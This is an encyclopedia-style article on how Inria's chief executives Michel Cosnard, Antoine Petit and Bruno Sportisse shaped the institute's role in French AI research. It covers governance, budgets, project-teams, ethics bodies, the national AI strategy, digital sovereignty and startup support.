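# Inria's chief executives and artificial intelligence: Michel Cosnard, Antoine Petit and Bruno Sportisse

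## What is Inria, and who has led it since 2006?

Inria is France's national research institute for digital science and technology. Its scientists work on computer science, control theory and applied mathematics, often with partners in medicine, farming, energy or defence. The French state founded the institute in 1967 under the Plan Calcul, a programme for national autonomy in computing, and made it a national institute in 1979. Michel Cosnard, Antoine Petit and Bruno Sportisse have led it for almost all the time since 2006. Over those years, artificial intelligence (AI) became central to French science policy, and the government asked Inria to coordinate the country's public research on it. Judging how much of this the three chief executives brought about requires knowing which decisions they could make and which were up to ministers, partners and researchers.

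### A public institute for digital science

Inria is legally a public scientific and technological establishment, like CNRS, France's much larger research organisation for all disciplines. The ministries for research and for industry jointly oversee Inria. France's research code, the *Code de la recherche* (Légifrance, 2024), lists eight tasks for the institute, including basic and applied research, technology transfer, expertise for public policy and work on technical standards. The list does not mention AI. The government last changed these tasks in 2014. Hcéres is the French agency that evaluates public research bodies, and its expert committee's *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024) calls 2014 "a distant era in the digital world" and asks the state to update the tasks.

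Inria spent €312.8 million in 2024 and took in €323.2 million, according to its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025). The state's general grant supplied €204.7 million of the income, or 63%. Another €100 million came from grants for particular research projects and programmes. Staff pay made up 76% of spending. The institute employed the equivalent of 3,013 full-time staff, about 1,227 of them paid with money that Inria has to raise beyond the general grant. Between 2018 and 2024, the workforce grew by more than 30% and spending by more than 40%.

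Inria's payroll does not include everyone who does research under its name. At the end of 2022 Hcéres counted 4,742 such people, of whom partner institutions employed 1,937. They work in nine centres, from Lille to Sophia Antipolis. Inria's headquarters are at Rocquencourt, west of Paris.

### The project-team

Inria does its research in project-teams, groups of ten to twenty researchers and engineers with one research plan and a limited life. Most teams are run jointly with a university, an engineering school, another research body or, in a few cases, a company. Inria had 220 project-teams in December 2022.

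A team begins when a group of scientists submits a plan to general management, which decides whether to create the team. This used to take 17 months on average, and Inria cut it to nine between 2018 and 2022. A team initially lasts four years, and management can then renew it, depending on an evaluation, up to a maximum of twelve years. Under the procedure Inria introduced in 2021, each team has its own panel of experts, who evaluate it in English. Inria asks them to disregard publication counts and similar metrics. Up to the end of 2023, three quarters of the experts were foreign. Teams on related themes also take part in a seminar about where their field should go next.

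The panel's findings go to Inria's evaluation commission, which has forty members. Staff elect twenty, and the chief executive appoints the other twenty. But the chair of the scientific council proposes half of the appointees, and half of the appointees must come from outside the institute.

A chief executive therefore has considerable say over which teams exist but not much over their daily work, and could not simply order half the institute to switch to machine learning. The scientists write the plan, outsiders judge the results, and many team members are employed elsewhere. Of the 1,464 permanent researchers and lecturers in the teams at the end of 2022, Inria paid only 716.

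The schedule also slows a new chief executive. If the four-year terms are spread evenly, about 55 teams come up for a decision each year, so a new chief executive needs four years to decide on every team, which is longer than Petit stayed.

Hcéres praised the model as agile and reported that other European institutes envy it. It also worried that teams working on neighbouring subjects may fail to coordinate, and that a group of fifteen people is too small for some of the largest problems. Both weaknesses give general management a reason to intervene.

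### What the chief executive controls

The chief executive (*président-directeur général*) chairs Inria's board and runs the institute. The current rules took effect in January 2024. Cosnard, Petit and Sportisse all first took the post under a 1985 decree, so the details may differ for them.

Under the code, the two supervising ministries advertise the post. A commission of four or six specialists, with equal numbers of women and men, interviews up to six candidates and gives the ministers a reasoned opinion on each. The ministers then propose a name, but the article does not require them to follow the commission's opinion. The appointment is made by decree for five years and can be renewed once.

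The chief executive authorises spending, manages the staff, decides how the institute's services are organised and picks the deputies. The chief executive can also open research centres and name their directors after consulting the scientific council. The board must approve the budget and the broad strategy. Of its 21 members, seven represent ministries, nine are outside figures whom the research and industry ministers select, and four are elected by staff. The chief executive sets the board's agenda and has the casting vote, but either supervising minister can block most board decisions within fifteen days. The ministers for the economy and for the budget can also veto the creation of a subsidiary or the purchase of a stake in a company, according to Légifrance.

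So a chief executive who wants to change the institute's course needs the state's agreement, usually through the performance contract, in which the state and Inria set goals for about five years. An outside evaluation comes first. Inria used the sixteen recommendations from a 2019 review to prepare its 2019–2023 contract, and the ten from a 2024 review to prepare the next one. The board adopted that contract, which runs to 2028, in December 2024.

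Hcéres found that management had put the 2019–2023 contract into practice, and with it what the committee called a major strategic reorientation towards France's "digital sovereignty". Interviewees repeatedly told the evaluators that Inria was still "in the middle of the ford", and the evaluators agreed that many of the changes were incomplete after five years. They recommended involving staff more closely in preparing the next contract.

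Three quarters of Inria's budget goes on pay, so management has less financial influence than the size of the budget implies. It can put modest sums behind chosen problems, mainly through the *Défi* ("challenge"), a four-year national project on a question too large for one team, with about €1 million on average. Inria launched 18 of these between 2018 and 2022, including one with the postal group La Poste on federated learning, a way of training AI models on data that stay where they are. Together they come to roughly €18 million over five years, compared with a budget of €260 million in 2022 alone. The change in who chooses the subjects is more telling. From 2013 to 2017 the project-teams proposed them in response to an open call; since 2018 they have shared the choice with the scientific directorate.

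Hiring probably matters more in the long run, because a permanent researcher may stay for decades. Inria recruited 99 junior permanent researchers in 2013–2017 and 182 in 2018–2022. The second figure includes people hired on a new kind of open-ended contract with some teaching. Inria also stopped requiring candidates to name a team that would take them, so management could hire someone for a subject and build a team around them. Seventeen such appointments led to twelve new teams. Four of these work on quantum computing, four on digital medicine and only two on machine learning, which suggests that AI was one priority among several even when management could choose the subjects freely.

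In 2022 Inria ran national programmes in six fields, including AI, and each programme reported to one of four deputy chief executives. Two further "missions", one for defence and security and one for AI, reported directly to the chief executive.

The chief executive is also largely responsible for partnerships, which can cause friction. Between July 2021 and the end of 2022, Inria signed new agreements with the universities around its centres, and most of the centres now carry the local university's name. The university presidents Hcéres interviewed were pleased, but CNRS, which has two institutes in Inria's fields and a workforce there about the size of Inria's, was not. The Hcéres committee reported tensions that were "sometimes sharp". It concluded that the dispute could endanger Inria's strategy if left unresolved, and asked the state to settle it. The chief executive can negotiate with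 CNRS but has no authority over it, and ministers have the final say in disputes between the two national bodies.

### Four appointments

Cosnard became chief executive in May 2006 and stayed for more than eight years. Petit succeeded him on 26 September 2014 for a five-year term, according to ERCIM News, the magazine of a European network of computing institutes that includes Inria. A later biography from CNRS (2022) gives October. Petit left before the end of his term to head CNRS, and François Sillion ran Inria as interim head from 22 January 2018. The President of the Republic appointed Sportisse by decree on 27 June 2018, according to ERCIM News.

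Sportisse's first five-year term ended in June 2023. Hcéres dates his reappointment to August of that year, and he signed the annual report of June 2025 as chief executive. A second five-year term starting in August 2023 would end in August 2028, and the code does not allow a third.

Cosnard was an established scientist when he took the post. According to a biography on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, he specialised in parallel algorithms, which divide a calculation among many processors working at once. He had also studied, as a sideline, the complexity of neural networks, the family of models behind most of today's AI. He started at CNRS in 1979 and later became a professor at the École normale supérieure de Lyon, where he founded a laboratory for parallel computing and directed it for a decade. He then moved into management at Inria, running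 the Lorraine centre from 1997 to 2000 and the Sophia Antipolis centre from 2001 until 2006. While at Sophia Antipolis he also directed a research ministry programme on grid computing, which pools distant machines for one task.

Petit's field was formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying what a system should do and checking that it does so. He applied them to parallel and real-time systems and was a professor at the École normale supérieure de Cachan. By the time he became head of Inria, he had spent ten years in research administration. In 2004 he became CNRS's scientific director for information and communication sciences, and later its director for the south-west. He joined Inria in the summer of 2006, a few months after Cosnard's appointment, to run the Paris-Rocquencourt centre, and became deputy head of the institute in September 2010. That job included relations with the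 supervising ministries, so he already knew the people who would have to approve his plans.

Sportisse also built part of his career at Inria, but he worked elsewhere for the six years before his appointment. He trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique and took a doctorate in applied mathematics under Bernard Larrouturou, who was a chief executive of Inria in the 1990s. In 2003, according to Inria's biography of him, he and Isabelle Herlin created a project-team on data assimilation, which means correcting a numerical model with new measurements, as weather forecasters do. From 2008 to 2012 he was Inria's director of technology transfer and innovation, in charge of getting research results into companies.

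He then went into government, first as adviser on digital affairs and innovation to the research minister, Geneviève Fioraso, and from 2013 as deputy chief of staff to Fleur Pellerin, the minister for the digital economy. There he led a programme that included the launch of French Tech, the state's initiative for startups. In 2014 he moved to Thuasne, a medium-sized maker of medical devices, as its deputy head. In 2016 he co-founded Skopai, a startup from the university in Grenoble that combines AI with automatic language processing. By 2018 the ministers for the economy, defence, research and digital affairs had asked him to design a European agency for breakthrough innovation.

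None of the three had built a research career in AI, though Cosnard had come closest to the field as a scientist and Sportisse as an entrepreneur. Sportisse is the only one whose biography lists a post in a minister's office or a job in a company, and his first public statement as chief executive fits that background. In June 2018, the regional news site WebTimeMedias reported that he promised to increase the impact of research and continue Petit's support for startups. He also said that Inria would take up its "new role" as operator of the national research plan for AI, a task the government had set before he arrived.

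## What did Michel Cosnard and Antoine Petit do about artificial intelligence?

AI was marginal among the priorities Cosnard set for Inria. It became more visible under Petit, mainly through a white paper and a project on the transparency of algorithms. By the time the government put Inria in charge of coordinating national AI research in March 2018, Petit had left for the CNRS and Inria had an interim head.

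### Cosnard's priorities

On 13 November 2012, Cosnard presented Inria's next strategic plan to a group of deputies and senators who advise parliament on science. Claude Kirchner, who oversaw research and technology transfer, accompanied him. *Audition de M. Michel Cosnard* (2012), the transcript published by the Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques, covers two hours of discussion and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

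Cosnard explained that Inria had used a series of such plans since 1994 to decide where to focus. The first favoured the web, which few people used at the time. From 2000 the institute moved into the life sciences, which made up a third of its activity by 2012. In 2008 it chose modelling and the security and reliability of software.

Kirchner then described the new plan, for 2013–2017. Researchers would work on models that combine several scales and account for uncertainty, the dependability of very large computer systems, turning large amounts of data into reliable knowledge, privacy, and interactive systems that start from the user's needs. Health, energy, the environment and education were among the main applications. Machine learning came up once, as a research theme of the Paris-Rocquencourt centre. The Nancy centre was studying how to emulate human perception and cognition.

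So Inria was doing AI research, but the plan did not treat it as a priority in its own right. The omission looks odder now than it would have then. Only a few weeks earlier, a neural network from the University of Toronto had won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and people usually date the AI boom from that result.

The two men said much more about formal proof, the use of mathematics and software to establish that a program or an argument is correct. Inria researchers had proved the correctness of a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. With Microsoft Research, they had also spent six years on a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result about finite groups. Cosnard told the parliamentarians that this was not just a curiosity, because tools that could handle 500 pages of mathematics could also prove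 simpler things, and that the aviation and bank-card industries were already using such methods. Inria's later work on trustworthy AI has a similar aim, which is to let engineers test, prove or certify what an AI system does.

Cosnard also repeatedly stressed how small Inria was. It had about 600 permanent researchers for more than twenty subjects, so on average fewer than thirty people worked on each, even the internet or security. He asked parliament to be careful about the tasks it gave the institute, which could not cover everything from front-line research to responsibility for such an enormous sector. When the deputy Anne-Yvonne Le Dain wanted Inria to help ministries choose their software, Cosnard replied that this was a job for Allistene, an alliance of research bodies, and that only the research ministry had ever asked him for such help. Less than six years later, the government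 gave Inria the sort of national responsibility he had been wary of, though only for AI.

Like his successors, Cosnard wanted France and Europe to treat digital technology as a strategic matter. He complained about politicians who invited the public to follow them on Twitter, and said a minister of agriculture would hardly tell people to shop at Carrefour. China had built its own search engine and microblogging services, and he could not understand why Europe did not support companies that might do the same. Yet he was happy to work with American firms as long as they did their research in France. The joint laboratory with Microsoft had created about thirty jobs in Paris, published its research and shared ownership of its software with Inria.

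### The 2014 evaluation

An outside committee visited Inria's headquarters in October 2013, towards the end of Cosnard's time, and reported in May 2014 to the agency that is now Hcéres. Inria then sorted its project-teams into five scientific domains:

- applied mathematics, computation and simulation
- architectures, software, programming and algorithms
- networks, systems and distributed computing
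- perception, cognition and interaction
- digital science for the life and environmental sciences

None of them was called AI. The committee did not object, and its advice would have made it harder for Inria to add a large new field. Inria had roughly doubled in size in ten years, and its funding had levelled off. The committee warned Inria against trying to lead in every subject, told it to keep to its limit of 200 project-teams (it had 162 in early 2013), and noted that it could take up new themes only by dropping old ones.

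They also found that management did not impose scientific directions on the teams. Even internationally known researchers had not really absorbed the institute's strategy. A strategic plan is therefore a poor guide to what people at Inria were working on. In 2010, when AI was not a stated priority, Inria researchers took over leadership of scikit-learn, a project begun elsewhere, and made its first public release. It became one of the world's most widely used machine-learning libraries.

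Under Cosnard, Inria campaigned for computing as a whole. It wanted the French to accept computer science as a science and not just a technique, and Hcéres described the institute as a driving force in this effort, from the Collège de France down to secondary schools. In 2009 the Collège de France, a Paris institution whose professors give free public lectures, created an annual chair in computer science in partnership with Inria. Researchers at Inria's Sophia Antipolis centre trained teachers to introduce the subject in lycées. Nobody had planned the campaign to benefit AI, but it did so later, when Petit ran Inria. The chair went in 2015–2016 to Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who lectured on deep learning.

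### Allistene and its ethics commission

Cosnard's most direct contribution to later AI policy was probably in research ethics, through Allistene, an alliance of digital research bodies. In 2009 the French government was grouping research bodies into alliances by field, beginning with the life sciences. SNCS (2009), a researchers' union, reported in April that Cosnard had been the first to welcome the idea, as a model for digital research. The union suspected that the alliances were a step towards merging the institutes, which the ministry denied. On 17 December the research minister created Allistene to coordinate a scattered field and make French companies more competitive. A document from the Assemblée nationale cites the near-disappearance of the French software industry as part of the background. Cosnard became the alliance's president and appeared in that role at a hearing whose record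 was published by the Sénat, the upper house.

The Allistene alliance brought together experts from its member institutions to plan research jointly. In July 2013, it and the digital "competitiveness clusters", regional networks of companies and laboratories, submitted a joint contribution to the national research strategy (Allistene, 2013). This joint planning was looser than the planning the state later assigned to Inria.

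Allistene also set up a commission on research ethics, known as CERNA. The idea came from the CNRS as well as Inria. According to Allistene's *Premier bilan 2010/2011* (2011), both published reports in 2010, the CNRS on ethics in computing research and Inria on creating an ethics committee. Kirchner told the 2012 hearing that Inria had since added an internal body to help management decide whether to approve particular projects and experiments. He gave companion robots and armed drones as examples of research that raised ethical questions.

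CERNA's president was Max Dauchet, an emeritus professor of computing in Lille. Dauchet (2014) asked who would be responsible for a robot that a person controls by thought, whether building humanlike robots should be taboo, and what would become of courage in a war between robots. The commission was more practical in its first report, *Éthique de la recherche en robotique*. It declined to lay down new ethical rules because the technology was changing so fast that they might soon be unsuitable. It preferred to make ethical thinking a normal part of research, and addressed its recommendations to institutions and scientists.

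This approach is limited because a commission that advises researchers has no power over the companies that deploy their inventions. But CERNA was early. Its second report, on machine learning, came out in 2017, well before the AI strategy existed. Its members later sat on the national digital ethics committee, and Kirchner became that committee's director. CNPEN (2022), the committee's description of its own work, also mentions cooperation with Inria. Cosnard supported and led the alliance in which this began, but a minister created the alliance and others did the thinking about ethics.

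After leaving Inria, Cosnard presided over Hcéres from 2015 to 2019.

### Petit's white paper and TransAlgo

When Petit took over in the autumn of 2014, Cosnard's plan still had three years to run. The performance contract for 2015–2019 closely followed that plan, according to *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique (INRIA)*, by the government inspectors Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues (2018). Petit therefore spent almost his whole term under goals that Cosnard had largely defined, and AI entered Inria's public positions by means other than the plan and the contract.

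The first was a white paper surveying AI, which Inria published in September 2016 as the opening volume in a series on the big problems of digital technology. Forty-five Inria researchers contributed, and Bertrand Braunschweig, who ran one of the institute's centres, edited it. The paper described the state of machine learning, robotics, language processing and other branches of AI, set out the open problems, and listed the Inria teams working on them. This showed outsiders where AI research was done at Inria, which had no AI department. The inspectors, who were mainly interested in services to companies, classed the paper as a benefit to society that brought in no money. They found it a quick introduction to the challenges of AI and the fears surrounding it.

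A law of 7 October 2016, the *loi pour une République numérique*, required public authorities to tell people how algorithms had contributed to decisions about them. Inria researchers had taken part in the public consultations on the bill. The minister for digital affairs, Axelle Lemaire, then asked Inria to build TransAlgo, a scientific platform for studying how transparent and accountable algorithms were. The researcher Nozha Boujemaa led it. People who use a ranking or recommendation service see only its results, so outsiders need special methods to check whether it treats people as its owner claims.

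It is harder to establish what Petit personally thought of this work. On 16 January 2018 he appeared before deputies as the President's candidate to lead the CNRS, and summed up his record at Inria. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Antoine Petit* (2018) shows that he named TransAlgo as an example of the institute's advice and expertise, together with Software Heritage, an archive of the world's source code that he compared to the library of Alexandria. He gave TransAlgo only half a sentence and cited no results. Unlike Software Heritage, it never became a lasting institution. He did not mention the white paper.

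He put more emphasis on scientific excellence, which he called the basis of everything else. He told the deputies that more than half of the researchers Inria recruited each year were foreign, and that its reputation had brought new partnerships with Facebook, Samsung and Fujitsu as well as the French groups Orange and Safran. He also credited it with doubling the number of startups that came out of Inria's research each year.

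Petit spoke most specifically about digital technology when asked about fake news. He warned that anyone could now forge an image or a recording and make another person appear to say any nonsense. He said Inria knew how to trace false stories to their origin, although it took time. He thought it "dramatic" that French teenagers received no proper digital education, which Cosnard had also called for earlier, for other reasons.

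### The national AI strategy

At the time of that hearing, the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani was preparing a report on AI for the government. Marc Schoenauer, a senior AI researcher at Inria, was on Villani's team. The report came out in late March 2018, and on 29 March President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy with about €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term. The strategy included a network of AI research institutes and a national research programme, which Macron asked Inria to coordinate.

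Inria was a natural choice because it was the only national research body devoted entirely to digital science, it already answered to both the research and industry ministries, and it had given the government an account of the field in its white paper. Braunschweig, who edited the paper, went on to coordinate the programme. But Petit had left Inria two months before the announcement, and in January he had not presented AI as a leading part of his record or plans. He probably contributed by publishing and supporting what his researchers had written. Macron made the decision, and Schoenauer and Braunschweig are more clearly connected to the strategy than Petit is.

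### What the auditors found in 2018

The inspectors completed their audit in the same month. The supervising ministries had ordered it in September 2016 and limited it to technology transfer and Inria's contribution to the economy. The audit shows how well management could steer the institute, but given its scope, it is not a verdict on Petit's record in AI or in research generally, which the inspectors praised.

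Inria earned €5.7 million a year from research contracts with companies. This was 15% more than in 2012 but only 2.47% of its 2016 budget, and a tenth of the project-teams brought in between 50% and 60% of the money, depending on the year. Lartail and colleagues approved of the emphasis on startups and thought the support for researchers who wanted to work with companies was well designed. They trusted the figures less, and found a gap, even at board level, between what Inria said about transfer and what it achieved. They criticised the board and the ministries for not asking harder questions.

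The inspectors also blamed incentives. Inria promoted researchers mainly for their science, and management did not make it clear enough that work with companies counted. A scientist who spent time on such work might publish less and damage their career. The inspectors acknowledged that some causes lay elsewhere, since many French companies could not absorb such advanced research, and partner institutions handled part of the teams' contracts.

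The inspectors and management disagreed most sharply over the next strategic plan, which Inria had begun to prepare under Petit. Management wanted the plan to deal only with science, and the inspectors asked in a heading whether this was a step backwards. Management replied that a strategic plan should set out scientific choices and that the performance contract would cover transfer, so the plan did not need to repeat it. Several other French research institutes separated the two documents in this way. The inspectors accepted that the documents had different purposes, but still feared that researchers would conclude that transfer was secondary. Because it seemed too late to change the plan, they recommended that all staff help prepare a separate transfer strategy as soon as the plan was finished. They also complained that general management had kept its distance from the audit, which did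 not help them obtain complete and consistent documents.

The 2014 evaluators had also found that transfer was less a part of Inria's culture than research was, but they thought that sacrificing scientific quality for it would be the worst solution. They had described relations with the ministries as rather distant, and wondered whether that was good for the freedom of research. The two reports suggest that the state left Cosnard and Petit fairly free to set scientific priorities. AI had a modest place in their plans mainly because of their own judgement and Inria's habit of letting researchers choose their subjects. Petit's successor inherited an excellent research institute and an unfinished plan, at a time when the ministries' own inspectors were urging the ministries to be more demanding.

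### Petit at the CNRS

Petit presented the deputies with six priorities for the CNRS: basic research, work across disciplines, cooperation with industry on breakthrough innovations, a stronger French presence abroad, better partnerships with universities, and scientific advice for politicians and the public. He mentioned AI once, under the last priority, in a list of subjects on which the CNRS could offer expertise. The list also included climate change, food, vaccines and radicalisation. No deputy asked him about AI. The committee approved his candidacy by 37 votes to none, with one abstention.

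Some of what he said would still matter for AI. He pointed out that a researcher starting out in France after a doctorate and one or two further research posts earned at most €2,500 a month before tax, and that a neighbouring country might offer double. One of his remedies was to let scientists divide their time between a public laboratory and a company, as many do in the United States. He also wanted temporary teams of, for example, biologists and mathematicians who would stay in their home laboratories.

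The CNRS did become important to French AI during his presidency. Its computing centre at Orsay, south of Paris, has housed the supercomputer Jean Zay since 2019. An international group of researchers used it in 2022 to train BLOOM, an open large language model. The state paid for Jean Zay as part of the national AI strategy, so it reflects the government's priorities more than Petit's. AISSAI, a centre the CNRS set up in 2021, is closer to the programme he had described to the deputies. It brings AI specialists together with physicists, biologists and others who want to use AI in their research, or whose ideas might improve AI.

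Petit's second term ended on 8 February 2026. On 10 June, the French president appointed the physicist Thierry Dauxois to succeed him.

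## What does Bruno Sportisse argue about digital sovereignty, AI and startups?

Sportisse argues that France can decide how it uses digital technology only if it has enough trained people and controls some of the software that everyone else builds on. He made this case at length on 18 March 2021, at a hearing before deputies studying national and European digital sovereignty under Philippe Latombe (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2021). AI was one of several examples discussed.

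### What sovereignty means and requires

Sportisse defined digital sovereignty as the ability to control how digital society develops, the values it rests on and its technical standards. A privacy law, for example, is not enough, because the regulator also needs the technical means to check that companies obey it. In medicine, someone has to decide who designs the algorithms that help doctors and when an algorithm may take over part of a doctor's work. Sportisse thought these were political decisions to make after public debate, but that a country could not make them properly without mastering the technology.

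He gave a more personal version in *Reprendre en main notre destin numérique*, a Conseil national du numérique interview from the same spring, where he described sovereignty as understanding what is happening and having a choice. He said people let digital services into their daily lives because they are so convenient, which he called a form of "voluntary servitude".

His first condition for sovereignty was trained people. He described a pyramid with schoolchildren who like science at the bottom, master's graduates higher up and researchers at the top. Inria had started at the bottom with *Chiche!*, a programme meant to let every first-year lycée pupil meet a digital scientist. Latombe pointed out that this would take ten to fifteen years to produce results, and asked which skills France lacked now. Sportisse would not name any, because he found it artificial to divide digital technology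 into separate needs such as AI and cloud computing. He said he was not particularly worried about researchers leaving for companies, as long as enough new ones arrived. Earlier in the hearing, however, he had warned that France would no longer be able to compete if the technology giants took all its researchers.

The second condition was control of critical infrastructure. Sportisse included the computing centres people usually think of, but also software, which is harder to see than a road or a telescope. Europe had largely given up on operating systems, so Google and Apple controlled most of what a phone could do. He was also concerned about web standards. He chaired the European branch of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets them, and wanted to keep a handful of companies from controlling it.

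### The scikit-learn example

Sportisse's AI example was toolkits, the libraries of ready-made code that programmers use to process data and train models. The most important ones are open source, so anyone can read, use and change them, but Sportisse argued that this doesn't settle who controls them. Developers learn a toolkit, courses teach it and companies build products on it, so whoever leads its development can steer all of them and has access to the people with the right skills. He said Facebook had this role in PyTorch and Google in TensorFlow. France was lucky to have scikit-learn, in his view, and had to keep supporting it, or other players would take over entirely.

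The later history of PyTorch only partly supports his argument. In September 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, handed the project to a new foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the board. No single company formally owns PyTorch any more, but the founding board members were all large American companies. TensorFlow fits Sportisse's argument less well, because many developers moved to PyTorch even though Google kept control of TensorFlow.

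Probabl, a spin-off from Inria, now offers support, training and certification for scikit-learn and similar libraries. Probabl and Inria's AI programme together set the plan for P16, a project to bring research software up to industrial standards. Inria describes P16 in its 2024 annual report under the heading "AI and sovereignty". The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2026) records that Probabl's head, Yann Lechelle, appeared before deputies in March 2026 on behalf of Eurostack, an association that campaigns for European digital infrastructure.

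Sportisse worried about Facebook's large say in PyTorch, an open toolkit, and Probabl also has a large say in scikit-learn. Probabl is French and far smaller, and its articles of association commit it to a social mission, but users who dislike its choices have the same protection as PyTorch users, the right to copy the code and continue without the company. Scikit-learn is mainly for statistical learning on fairly structured data, whereas developers use PyTorch or its rivals to build the large neural networks behind chatbots. Supporting scikit-learn therefore keeps France strong in data analysis but does not give it a substitute for PyTorch.

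### Trustworthy AI

Latombe asked whether the state should approve medical algorithms as it approves medicines. Sportisse replied that the question went well beyond medicine. For him, trustworthy AI means algorithms that someone has certified, proved or validated. But a learning algorithm changes with the data it receives, so a certificate for the algorithm alone could soon become outdated. He therefore wanted to certify the whole chain, from the data to the algorithm and back again. Trusted third parties would vouch for the results, following standards and a legal framework.

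He also warned against rules so rigid that they would prevent innovation. He did not say how strict the rules should be, how often a system that keeps learning would need a new certificate, or whether medical algorithms needed their own law, which Latombe had asked.

Sportisse argued in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire in autumn 2021 that "it takes digital technology to regulate digital technology". His example was Regalia, a pilot project with the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. He had told the Conseil national du numérique that regulators need algorithms that monitor algorithms to catch online platforms that break consumer or competition law. TransAlgo, the platform Inria built under Petit, had studied similar problems, but Regalia had a public regulator as its partner from the start.

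INESIA, France's institute for evaluating AI and its security, has since put the idea of trusted third parties into practice. Through it, Inria and three other public bodies develop ways to test models and help the authorities apply the EU's AI Act. But Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy chief executive for science, told a parliamentary hearing on 2 April 2026 that guarantees for AI models were still poorly developed, although people had talked about trustworthy AI for years. He saw little progress for statistical AI, which learns from data, and said "we are very far" from what is needed (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026).

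Gerbeau was more hopeful about software that AI writes. He suggested pairing code-writing models with the formal proof tools that Cosnard had defended before parliament in 2012. These tools suit programs whose exact behaviour engineers can specify. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a tumour in a scan, so proof helps much less with the medical algorithms Latombe had asked about.

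### The 2019–2023 performance contract

The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and the secretary of state for digital affairs, Cédric O, signed Inria's performance contract on 18 February 2020, more than a year into the period it covered. Sportisse read the deputies a line from the contract's preamble saying that Inria must accept being "a tool of the nation's sovereignty and digital strategic autonomy". He admitted that this was a significant thing for an academic institution to say about itself.

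The contract's themes included cybersecurity, quantum computing, digital health, sustainable development and trustworthy AI "for the benefit of our industry". Inria's *Objectives and performance contract 2019-2023* (2020) has three parts, on strategic objectives, support for research universities and indicators of impact. A ministry annex lists the indicators, and these are some of those with targets:

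| Indicator | 2018 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Startup projects supported each year | 11 | 100 in 2023 |
| Share of project-teams run jointly with companies | 0 | 10% in 2023 |
| Open-source programs with worldwide impact | 4 | 10 in 2023 |
| Time needed to create a project-team | 22 months | 4 months from 2020 |
| Exploratory projects, relative to the number of project-teams | 2% | 10% from 2020 |
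| European funding, without European Research Council grants | €5 million | €15 million in 2023 |

The targets follow Sportisse's argument fairly closely. The target for joint teams is part of a goal of supporting companies with a French base, the target for open-source programs reflects his view of software as infrastructure, and another target required *Chiche!* to reach a whole year group by 2023. But none of the indicators in Inria's annex mentions AI or measures whether France has become less dependent on others. One target, listed under strengthening "the feeling of French digital pride", was for more than 20% of the public to recognise Inria's name.

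Inria missed at least one of these targets by a wide margin. Creating a project-team took nine months in 2022, more than twice what the contract allowed. This was still well below the starting figure, which Hcéres put at 17 months rather than 22.

### A hundred startup projects a year

The startup target came from a minister's request. In January 2019 Bpifrance, the state investment bank, launched a plan to create more companies from laboratory research. Inria (2019) announced a partnership with the bank that November, and reported that Vidal had recently asked it to support more than 100 startup projects a year by 2023. Sportisse hardly needed persuading, since he had helped to launch French Tech and had co-founded a startup.

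The case for startups is partly technical. In *Le soutien à la création entrepreneuriale dans la deeptech numérique*, a presentation on Inria's support for founders, Pellat (2022) argued that a company cannot simply pick up a research result in digital science and use it. Someone who has mastered the technology must first turn the result into a product and then create a company to launch it. Sportisse also gave the deputies a strategic reason. The technology giants surround themselves with startups and take tools and talent from them when they need a new product, and he thought France and Europe had to learn to build such ecosystems too.

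Inria Startup Studio takes on people before they have a company. According to Inria (2023), it pays the salaries of up to two people for a year and adds a budget of up to €10,000. The founders work in one of Inria's nine centres and receive training, advice and introductions. A committee meets every month to choose projects. Its three criteria, according to an Inria brochure, are the founders' commitment, their technical ability and a first idea of a product and its market. Those who then start a company sign a licence with Inria to use the technology.

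Since 2019, 32% of participants have been young PhDs and another 29% have come from outside academia, so most are not established professors. This fits Sportisse's wish to encourage people who take risks instead of following the usual academic path. Paying them is also expensive. With 100 projects a year and two salaries each, Inria would be paying 200 founders, equal to almost 7% of its staff in 2024.

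Inria has said less about whether it reached 100. The studio's page in its 2024 annual report describes four startups and lists eight prizewinners but does not give the number of projects supported. The target was also easier to meet than it sounds, because it counted projects rather than companies created or companies that survived. Hcéres noted a determined policy in favour of startups and included it in a list of changes, most of which Inria had not fully completed.

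All four startups on that page use or protect AI. DeepHawk, which inspects factory products with a system that needs little training data, raised €1 million in December 2024. Hope Valley AI is developing tools to detect breast cancer early. Pulse Audition makes glasses that help people with hearing loss follow speech in noisy places, and the Franco-Italian group EssilorLuxottica announced in January 2025 that it was buying the company. Skyld, which protects AI models on phones and other devices, spent a year at the studio and then joined an accelerator at the University of California, Berkeley. These results are respectable for a public programme, but they are weak evidence of digital sovereignty, because founders can sell to anyone and a successful French startup may become part of the foreign ecosystem it was supposed to balance.

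### Generative AI

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, twenty months after the hearing, and made Sportisse's worry about dependence on a few American companies much more topical. His editorial in the annual report of June 2025 does not mention AI at all, though it would have been an obvious place to discuss this worry. He wrote, as he had argued in 2021, that Inria's main task was to contribute to the nation's digital sovereignty through research and innovation. He put more emphasis than before on Inria's national responsibilities and on working with other disciplines. The editorial gives no sign that generative AI had changed his argument, but it is weak evidence of what he thinks about a subject it leaves out.

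In the same report, Guillaume Avrin, the government's national coordinator for AI, said that calls for projects on generative, embedded, trustworthy and frugal AI had mobilised more than €300 million since 2023. Sportisse had told the deputies in 2021 that nobody builds digital sovereignty through calls for projects. It takes working ecosystems that develop at their own pace, he said, and relying on public money alone risks opportunism. He preferred lasting partnerships with agreed technical plans, such as Inria's with the German AI research centre DFKI.

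Gerbeau's remarks on generative AI come close to Sportisse's reasoning about toolkits. At the hearing in April 2026 he singled out Prism, OpenAI's writing environment for scientists. If enough researchers adopt such tools, he said, the owners will have direct access to research that is still being written. Inria had just launched a programme to develop alternatives, but he thought this was not enough without a European effort. He also wanted to find alternatives to the technology giants' enormous models. Willow, a robotics and computer vision team at Inria, has developed algorithms that could run on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, at a hundredth of the cost.

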